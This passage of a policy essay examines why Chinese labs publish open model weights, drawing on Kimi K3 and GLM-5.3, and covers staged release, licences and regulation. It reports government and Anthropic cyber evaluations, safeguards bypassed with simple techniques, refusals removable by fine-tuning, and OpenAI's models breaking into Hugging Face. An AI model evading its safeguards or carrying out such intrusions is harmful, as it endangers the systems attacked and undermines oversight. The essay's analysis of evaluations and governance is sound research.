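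Lin Junyang's resignation from Qwen in March 2026 provides a rough test of the norm explanation. Lin was Qwen's technical lead and its best-known representative among open-source developers. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told employees that the company would keep its open-source strategy. If advocates like Lin had been keeping Qwen open, it would probably have become more closed after he left. Yet that summer Alibaba previewed a new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and promised to publish its weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Alibaba had kept the equivalent model closed a year earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had raised the standard for free models, which made a closed Qwen harder to sell, although Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot. A promise is weaker evidence than a release, and Lin's former colleagues may share his views, but the move towards openness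 after he left fits firm strategy better than researcher norms.

Moonshot's licences have become stricter as its models have improved. In July 2025 it asked only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name Kimi K2. For K3, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) compares the two licences and credits Moonshot with honesty for now calling K3 "open weight" instead of open source.

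On the day the weights came out, seven providers already offered K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Competition had not pushed the price down, perhaps because K3 is expensive to run or because the hosts have to share their income with Moonshot. Either way, Moonshot lost less by releasing K3 than it would have under a plain MIT licence. A lab that cared only about spreading its work would have had no reason to add the clause.

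### Why Kimi K3's weights came eleven days after the launch

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, said that day that it would release the weights on 27 July (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)), and did so. It may have delayed the weights to allow time for safety tests, for extra sales, or for other companies to get ready to run the model.

Hosts needed the time. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, and its new design did not work well with the usual software. Hosts normally save computing power by storing a model's work on the opening of a text and reusing it when another request starts the same way. K3's design made this harder. vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular program for running models, reported on 22 July that Moonshot had written a solution to publish with the weights. Partners approved by Moonshot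 and vLLM's developers were already testing the software. Moonshot had run out of capacity, so it had good reason to want other companies' servers running K3 from the first day.

The evidence for a safety delay is weak. AISI and CAISI published their tests of K3 on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

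Moonshot set the date for releasing K3's weights a week before AISI and CAISI published these results, which could have reassured it that K3 was well behind the closed models. Four days before the release, Moonshot learned that K3's safeguards had not prevented offensive hacking. It kept to the date, although it would not be able to add filters for every user once the weights were out.

The delay also made Moonshot the main seller of K3 for eleven days, but it could not benefit fully because it had to turn away new subscribers after three days. Negotiating with large hosts under the new licence may have been worth more than being the main seller. Capacity is therefore the best explanation for the delay, and sales are the second best.

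### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, in contrast, said openly that it was waiting for safety reasons. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it and selected security partners tested the model. GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai had not intended it to become so good at exploiting them. On a test of exploitation, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78%.

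Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Wagner is well placed to know, but he is not quite neutral because Concordia wrote its framework for open-weight risks with Z.ai.

*Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, summarises three layers of protection that Z.ai described. The company filtered requests before they reached the model, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Z.ai acknowledged that only the trained refusals would still work once people had the weights. An attacker can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model.

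The published safety evidence is thin for all four labs. Z.ai's model card gives many scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety evaluations that justified the delay, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. It also lists a score of 78.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at finding vulnerabilities, but this measures the model's capability, not its resistance to misuse. The hacking tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that outsiders could read before the release came from the British and American governments. DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights.

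Giving security firms early access during the delay was a reasonable precaution, and also a good way for Z.ai to find customers. Z.ai said in September that cybersecurity had become the first specialised market in which GLM-5.3 earned substantial revenue, and that 100 security companies were using GLM models in their products or their work.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 17 September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built complete, working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Securities Times, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 56 times. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws and turned them into a working attack in an isolated environment.

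When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Their head start lasted less than five months, until Z.ai released a model of similar ability to everyone.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what attackers face, but it reflects less fairly on Z.ai's care, because no open-weight developer can force users to run filters. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it benefits when customers and officials worry about GLM-5.3, though it did acknowledge that the model could also help defenders.

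Securities Times' article on the report, published the next day, carried no reply from Z.ai but referred to the safeguards the company had described in August. Z.ai had argued then that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed an open shield. It promised to check open-source projects for flaws, and said small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed suppliers. This argument had some practical basis, since Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models.

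Outside opinion was divided. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's failure is much less reassuring given GLM-5.3's 50 complete attacks in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports a different defence from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who said the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. That argument would hold even if Anthropic's measurements were right, so the two sides disagree partly about how much hacking risk is worth accepting to avoid such concentration.

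### If the constraints ease

If the Chinese labs publish because they are constrained, they are likely to close their models when they take the lead, get enough chips or have to answer to shareholders, whereas if they publish out of conviction, they are likely to keep them open.

Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) notes that Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong. The company still published GLM-5.3, so a stock market listing evidently does not force a lab to stop releasing weights. But Z.ai was still a little behind the leaders, scoring 60 on a general index against 63 for Claude Opus 5, and it was earning money from subscriptions and its API. Its shareholders had little reason to object to a release that brought in customers. Z.ai's licences are also fairly generous. It released Flash under the plain MIT licence, and noze's *GLM-5.3* indicates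 that the main model's licence adds only a mild condition.

*Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), a post on the personal blog koutian.is-a.dev that cites Tencent's news service, reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first round of outside funding. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and Liang himself took part. Liang had previously rejected outside funding, a listing and commercialisation, so he has already changed his mind about some of his principles, though not yet about openness. After the minutes leaked, he reportedly paused a further funding round and postponed plans to list DeepSeek's shares, which suggests that he values control more than money. If he keeps control, a listed DeepSeek might stay open because of his beliefs, whatever its other shareholders want.

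None of the four labs leads the whole field, so nobody has seen what a Chinese lab does once it is ahead. Moonshot and Z.ai come closest. Their models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, tied as the best open-weight models on a general index in August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot has restricted large hosts, but both labs still publish their weights. Alibaba probably has the most money and chips of the four. It kept its largest models closed in 2025, as the strategic view predicts, but then promised to open the next one, though it was just as rich. Competition from Kimi K3 could be a strategic reason for the change, but nobody could have predicted it from Alibaba's resources alone.

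The United States has since made chips harder for Chinese labs to get. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had used such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

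The rule will not help much to distinguish conviction from constraint, because both explanations predict that a lab with fewer chips will keep publishing. The rule may make publishing more attractive, since an American host can presumably still run Kimi K3 for its own customers on chips that Moonshot cannot rent. But a lab that releases one major model a year depends on that model's revenue for longer, so it loses more by giving the model away. By early December, no lab had had time to train a new flagship model under the rule.

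DeepSeek's motives would be easier to judge if it had more chips. Liang told investors he was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, and if they become good and plentiful, DeepSeek may be able to serve all its customers itself. Foreign customers' distrust would still give it a commercial reason to publish weights, but not to let large competitors host them without paying. If DeepSeek still released its best model under the unmodified MIT licence then, conviction would be the more likely reason.

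## If norms drive release: spreading staged release among researchers

Suppose Liang Wenfeng is right that openness is mainly a matter of culture, and labs publish weights because their researchers think they should. People who want labs to test models first and release them in stages would then need to change what researchers expect of one another.

A new practice can spread through a profession in several ways. Researchers copy people they admire. Conferences and journals can require the practice for publication. Teachers and software can make it so routine that nobody has to decide to do it. Colleagues can also think less of those who skip it, which Merton thought was how scientists kept one another sharing their findings. AI researchers have tried all of these methods since about 2018, though mostly for practices that require less of a lab than staged release does.

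Mira Murati's career shows how staged release might spread from one lab to another. She was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). She now leads Thinking Machines, which published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with API access for a few users, then opening the API to everyone under monitoring, then letting people fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and publishing the weights last. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to obey harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than other open models.

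Researchers who value openness may listen to a lab that publishes its weights. But Thinking Machines gave up little by being cautious with Inkling, which was well short of the frontier, and it has not yet said what test result would make it stop a release. It also runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so the extra step it recommends suits its business.

Peers also need a chance to object before the weights are released. Linåker and colleagues note that most teams train open language models with little outside help. As a result, researchers elsewhere usually don't see a model until it is too late to suggest a delay.

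### What researchers say they would accept

Björkegren mentions a 2025 YouCongress poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The poll is weak evidence about norms, because someone can oppose a legal ban and still think a lab should hold such a model back. But it does suggest experts disagree even about the most dangerous models.

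An older survey is more informative. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. It ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was partway through releasing GPT-2. The survey found that 59% agreed, but only 20% strongly, that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before work comes out.

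Of the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. Most of the rest did not favour secrecy, and on average respondents thought sharing models should be encouraged but not required. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. Someone with these views could easily accept a staged release, as long as the lab had a reason for the delay.

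However, agreeing with a survey question commits researchers to nothing, and the 17% who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't reply. The answers are also seven years old. Since 2019, models that can write working cyberattacks have become available to download, but researchers have also built careers on Llama and Qwen, so opinion could have moved in either direction.

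Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review. Teaching the subject might therefore increase that support, although the link may exist because people who already worry about risks choose to learn about it. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations scored above 2, and Facebook scored lowest of the American companies. A scientific society might therefore promote staged release more successfully than a company, especially one that sells closed models.

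Researchers are sometimes willing to act on their disapproval. In the survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project, and Google did not renew the contract. Far fewer researchers seem likely to resign because their lab published a model two months too early.

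### Recommendations and conference rules

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups, made the most direct attempt to change publication norms. In May 2020 it held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which warned that common norms would be hard to create because AI researchers work in different settings and have different funders. The resulting white paper, announced in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

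Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes several alternatives to publishing everything at once. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, release weaker versions first, or hold back until another group is close to the same result. They can also announce a release date, or a date on which they will reconsider.

The same page lists ways careful researchers could lose out. A competitor might use their delay to launch a similar system. A conference that requires public data might reject their paper. A talented young researcher might prefer a lab without any review, because publishing everything is better for a career. These problems shrink if most labs adopt the practice together, but they fall mostly on the first labs to adopt it. The Partnership on AI also worried that companies would use responsible publication as cover for protecting their intellectual property,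 which is roughly what critics later said of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The recommendations were voluntary and have not produced a settled practice for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes governance as still lagging on how, when and whether to release powerful models. It proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety rather than "ideology or precedent".

A conference has more power because it can turn papers away. In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to state their work's broader impacts. According to Zhang and colleagues, it rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year after ethics advisers reviewed them. That is very few for a conference that receives thousands of submissions, though some authors may have changed or withheld their work in advance.

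NeurIPS later used a checklist, which *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces with its authors' answers. One question is whether they discussed potential negative societal impacts, and they answered yes and named the section. Another is whether they included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. The checklist therefore encourages researchers to consider harm and to share their materials, but it gives no guidance for cases where sharing could cause harm.

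Even a strict conference rule would miss most important releases, because a company can put weights on Hugging Face without submitting a paper. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) raised a similar problem for papers, which researchers can post on preprint servers before any thorough review.

### Model cards

Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, have spread much further than impact statements could. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. Some of them later moved to Hugging Face, which built model cards into its site, so developers fill in a standard page when they upload a model.

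In January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). All but two had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model.

The practice became almost universal in only seven years, and the template is probably the main reason. But the sections on risk are optional, and many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. They don't explain how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

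Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how much its card covered governance. The developer's identity predicted coverage much better. Meta and Google, for example, wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for Qwen. If users and peers punished thin documentation, popular models would probably have better cards. Developers can apparently skip this work without losing users, which makes it less likely that disapproval alone will get labs to stage their releases, especially since staging takes far more work than filling in a template.

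### Licences that restrict use

BigScience helped popularise a different compromise when it published BLOOM under a licence that forbids particular uses, such as breaking the law or spreading false information. Licences with these behavioural-use clauses are often called RAILs, for Responsible AI Licences.

RAIL licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that they covered 1% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Much of this growth came from image generators, after the developers of Stable Diffusion chose one. People seem to have been copying a respected example, though some may have had to keep the licence of a model they adapted.

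By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*). The number of repositories with such clauses still rose, from 41,700 to about 79,000, because the site was growing so fast. The later study seems to use a broader definition, which would make the fall in share look smaller than it was.

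The 2024 study included interviews with four experienced developers who had chosen these licences. They said they wanted to release their work openly but worried about what people would do with it. A licence let them release the work while forbidding misuse, which may explain its appeal. It may also make staged release harder to promote, since a developer who has forbidden misuse can feel no need to wait.

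The prohibitions do little if nobody enforces them, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence severely lacking. Even finding out which restrictions apply is difficult. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced how models on Hugging Face are derived from one another through changes such as fine-tuning and merging. A new model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but its developer has to restate the parent's restrictions by hand, and many do not. The share of models with a visible restriction halves every 1.31 steps of descent, so only about 20% still show one after three steps (0.5^(3/1.31) ≈ 0.20). Beyond about seven steps, outsiders cannot tell from public information what rules apply to at least 80% of the models.

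Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies for Hugging Face. Copying restrictions from parent models to their derivatives would not alone make much difference without almost perfect enforcement, because many model families begin with a model that has no stated terms. Requiring every uploader to declare terms helped even with moderate enforcement. A platform could presumably ask in the same way whether a developer had tested a model for dangerous abilities, and display the answer.

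Some developers ask users to agree to a use policy before downloading a model's weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model whose gated download page records each user's acceptance. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that users never clearly accepted, and recording acceptance helps with this problem. But Apertus also carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which in their view grants such broad rights that it leaves little room for restrictions. Users who agree to the policy can also still pass the weights to people who haven't.

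### When caution looks like a breach

The main obstacle to spreading staged release is that researchers already have a norm that favours openness. Withholding weights looks like poor science to researchers who work on models trained on satellite images and similar data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a review of that field, lists unpublished weights as the first of five "troubling trends" and found that 39% of papers released no weights. It recommends that authors publish the weights of any satellite-image model meant for reuse, or name the constraint that prevents them from doing so.

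The second half of that recommendation leaves room for caution, since a developer could name an unfinished safety test as the constraint. The free-software ethic is less flexible. Its first freedom, often called Freedom 0, is to run a program for any purpose, so even a sensible behavioural-use clause violates it. The Open Source Initiative wrote its definition of open-source AI partly in response to the spread of such clauses, according to McDuff and colleagues.

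In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied how people who hold this ethic reason when they know that others misuse their work. They interviewed 11 members of a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. An earlier study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project publicly opposed this use, and the researchers chose it because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.

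Its members gave several reasons for not restricting the software. They said their licence gave everyone a freedom to use it that they could not take back, although the project's leaders had chosen the licence. Some called the software a neutral tool and compared themselves to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Others said deepfakes would spread whatever the project did, because "this genie's out of the bottle". A few argued that more deepfakes would make people safer by teaching them to distrust video, much as Hugh Zhang had argued about GPT-2.

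The paint comparison leaves out how much design affects use. One member admitted that a built-in filter would stop many people who wanted to make pornography, because most of them lacked the skill to remove it. The argument from inevitability is stronger, since several similar programs existed. But the members of every project can make the same argument, which leaves nobody responsible.

The members banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes and refused to give technical advice on making them. This created a second community norm that did not break the first, because Freedom 0 guarantees the right to use the code but does not oblige anyone to teach others how. But one leader sometimes overlooked pornographic uses he learned of from crash reports, because the reports helped him improve the software.

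The leaders published their ethical statement partly because Google had removed the project from its search results and GitHub had put its code behind a login page. They also adopted a code of conduct so that GitHub would remove the login requirement. Hugging Face could put similar pressure on developers who publish untested models. This would affect the largest labs less, because they can host their own weights and do not depend on volunteers.

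### What computer security did differently

People can learn to delay publication within an open culture, as they have in computer security. Howard compared the delay of GPT-2 with the practice in that field, where someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, leaves the norm of openness mostly intact because everyone expects publication to follow.

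Labs could copy this by announcing a date for releasing the weights when they launch a model, as Z.ai roughly did with GLM-5.3. But a promised date makes it awkward to act on a bad result. Moonshot, for example, kept to its date for Kimi K3 despite what government testers had found. It might be wiser for labs to promise a date for deciding whether to release the weights, and to say in advance which results would change that decision.

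It also helps if the proposal comes from people who publish weights. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. Developers would publish the least dangerous models freely, stage or restrict the release of those in the middle zone, and suspend the release of the most dangerous. Tse and colleagues write that the question is often which release channel to use, rather than whether to release. Researchers who would reject a rule against publishing may accept a rule about the order of release steps.

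The comparison with security has weaknesses. A person who finds a bug in Windows knows to tell Microsoft, but the Partnership on AI points out that nobody is in charge of fixing people's tendency to believe fake videos. A lab could warn researchers who work on detection, but it would have to decide whom to include, and others might accuse it of gatekeeping.

A more serious difference is that publishing a software flaw is relatively safe once users have installed the fix, whereas a dangerous model remains dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the developer cannot ensure every downloaded copy gets safety updates. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

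The comparison with coordinated disclosure works best for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders early access so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model. The delay has the same purpose in both cases, but it protects only those who finish their repairs in time. In biology, the equivalent of a repair might be a vaccine, which Amodei pointed out takes years.

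### One group is enough

A norm of caution can also fail when nearly everyone follows it. In the earlier GPT-2 example, each group had an independent 10% chance of publishing. With ten groups, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is about 65% (1 – 0.9¹⁰). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger.

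The table shows how much a norm would have to achieve.

| Each group's chance of releasing | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 10% for all ten | 65% |
| 5% for all ten | 40% |
| 1% for all ten | 10% |
| 1% for nine, 50% for the tenth | 54% |

A norm that halves every group's willingness to publish would be a great success compared with impact statements and licences, but it still leaves a 40% chance of release. One group that rejects the norm can undo most of the others' restraint, as the GPT-2 replications showed. The chance of release falls when fewer groups can build the model, so a norm is more likely to work at the frontier, where training costs are high, than among hobbyists.

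One willing group is also enough to release a harmless model so that everyone can benefit. A norm against releasing anything would be wasteful, so researchers need a way to tell which models to delay.

Sharing test results would help with this, and would also weaken the curse. The 65% figure assumes that the groups judge independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10%, even though no group had become more cautious, but they could still all be wrong together. Shared evidence can also only resolve disagreements about facts. A lab that thinks concentrated power is a greater danger than hacking could accept every test result and still publish the weights.

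## If strategy drives release: changing what firms gain from testing and staging

Moonshot's executives may have been acting in the firm's interest when they published Kimi K3's weights on schedule, despite what government testers had found. If so, a stronger norm of caution among researchers would have mattered only if it changed what the firm stood to gain or lose from the release. Regulators, courts, customers and model hosts can change those gains and losses directly.

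### When testing pays

A firm that cares only about profit tests a model before release if

cost of tests + cost of delay < penalties avoided + business won + incident losses avoided.

Firms weigh penalties by the chance of getting caught. The business they win through testing comes from customers who ask for test results. Delaying the release of weights may cost a lab less than it seems to, because a lab that opens its API first is the only seller until the weights come out. The delay costs most when a rival is about to publish something similar.

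The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also restrict access to a model. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Small lab | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €500m | €200bn |
| Largest possible fine | €15m | €6bn |
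| Loss if the EU orders the model off the market | €100m | €1bn |
| **Expected penalty for skipping tests, 5% chance of getting caught** | **€5.75m** | **€350m** |
| **Expected penalty, 25% chance** | **€28.75m** | **€1.75bn** |
| Cost of tests and delay | €20m | €20m |

If the chance of being caught is 5%, only the large firm tests. The small lab would test if one customer worth €15 million in profit insisted on seeing the results, or if inspectors became much better at catching offenders. The example exaggerates the penalties, since regulators rarely impose the maximum.

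Testing can also add to a firm's legal risk, because a bad result leaves a record that executives knew about a danger. A company that expects lawsuits might therefore prefer not to test. A legal duty to test removes this advantage, because failing to test then counts against the company.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including developers based elsewhere. They must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties but not the copyright policy or the summary.

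To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or set special terms for users above a certain size. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Kimi K3's probably does not, because it requires a separate agreement for large hosts.

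The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though developers can contest this and the Commission can add models below the line. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion weights per token, would therefore cross the line after about

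10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

A lab with more efficient methods could build an equally dangerous model and stay below it.

Above the threshold, a developer must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The evaluation matters more than the protection against theft, which means little once anyone can download the weights.

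The EU's voluntary code of practice explains what these duties involve. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a report for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. The signatory must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. Testers should draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, which for published weights presumably means fine-tuning it. The code also lists staged access, including holding back the weights at first, as a possible safeguard but does not require it.

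Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Firms that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from a Chinese business newspaper, describes how the AI Office has since been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The office can even order a developer to withdraw a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

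The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By October, critics were faulting the Commission for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

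Slow enforcement does more harm with open weights, because an order to withdraw them would stop reputable European hosts from offering them but would not delete copies already downloaded. The threat of a fine therefore does little unless it changes what a firm does before release.

### American rules

In the United States, federal rules put more pressure on closed models than on open ones. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly does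 not authorise compulsory licences for publishing or releasing models.

Officials presented the resulting framework to companies in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the framework said it left out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption covers models made by American companies. These models might still face review later if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report by China's state news agency.

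The review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that on 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and in July officials approved a wider launch. The think tank opposes Trump, but these events support its argument that companies now expect to need permission.

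The exemption spares open-weight developers this pressure, although they, unlike closed developers, cannot repair a mistake. A market leader will not publish its weights just to gain the exemption. In the earlier example, publishing would cost the leader $4 billion in model revenue. If it would have earned that over a year, a month's delay would cost only about $0.33 billion. But under the exemption, a follower that already intends to publish has no federal reason to test first.

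In September, Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in signing a voluntary White House accord on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month, and to set control standards and create independent committees to review compliance by the end of January. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) notes that they had not yet fully defined which areas the controls must monitor. An auditor could do a thorough job under this accord without testing what an attacker could do with published weights.

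State law goes a little further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework and report risk assessments when they release a model, whether or not they publish its weights. Most open-weight developers are probably too small, or train with too little computing power, for these duties to apply.

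*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stricter proposals that were before Congress in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. Testing before internal use would suit open-weight models well, because the developer can still cancel the release. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

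### Chinese rules

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of this process concerns the chatbot's answers, including those about politics. The regulation does not cover developers who don't offer such a service, and it does not require anyone to test weights for hacking or biological capabilities before uploading them.

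Chinese labs therefore know the rules for their own chatbots much better than the rules for publishing weights. Still, Webster thought Beijing could stop releases whenever it wished, so a lab's executives have to guess what officials would tolerate. A lab may avoid embarrassing the government, but it gains little from careful testing if officials have never said which results would worry them.

### Damages, customers and reputation

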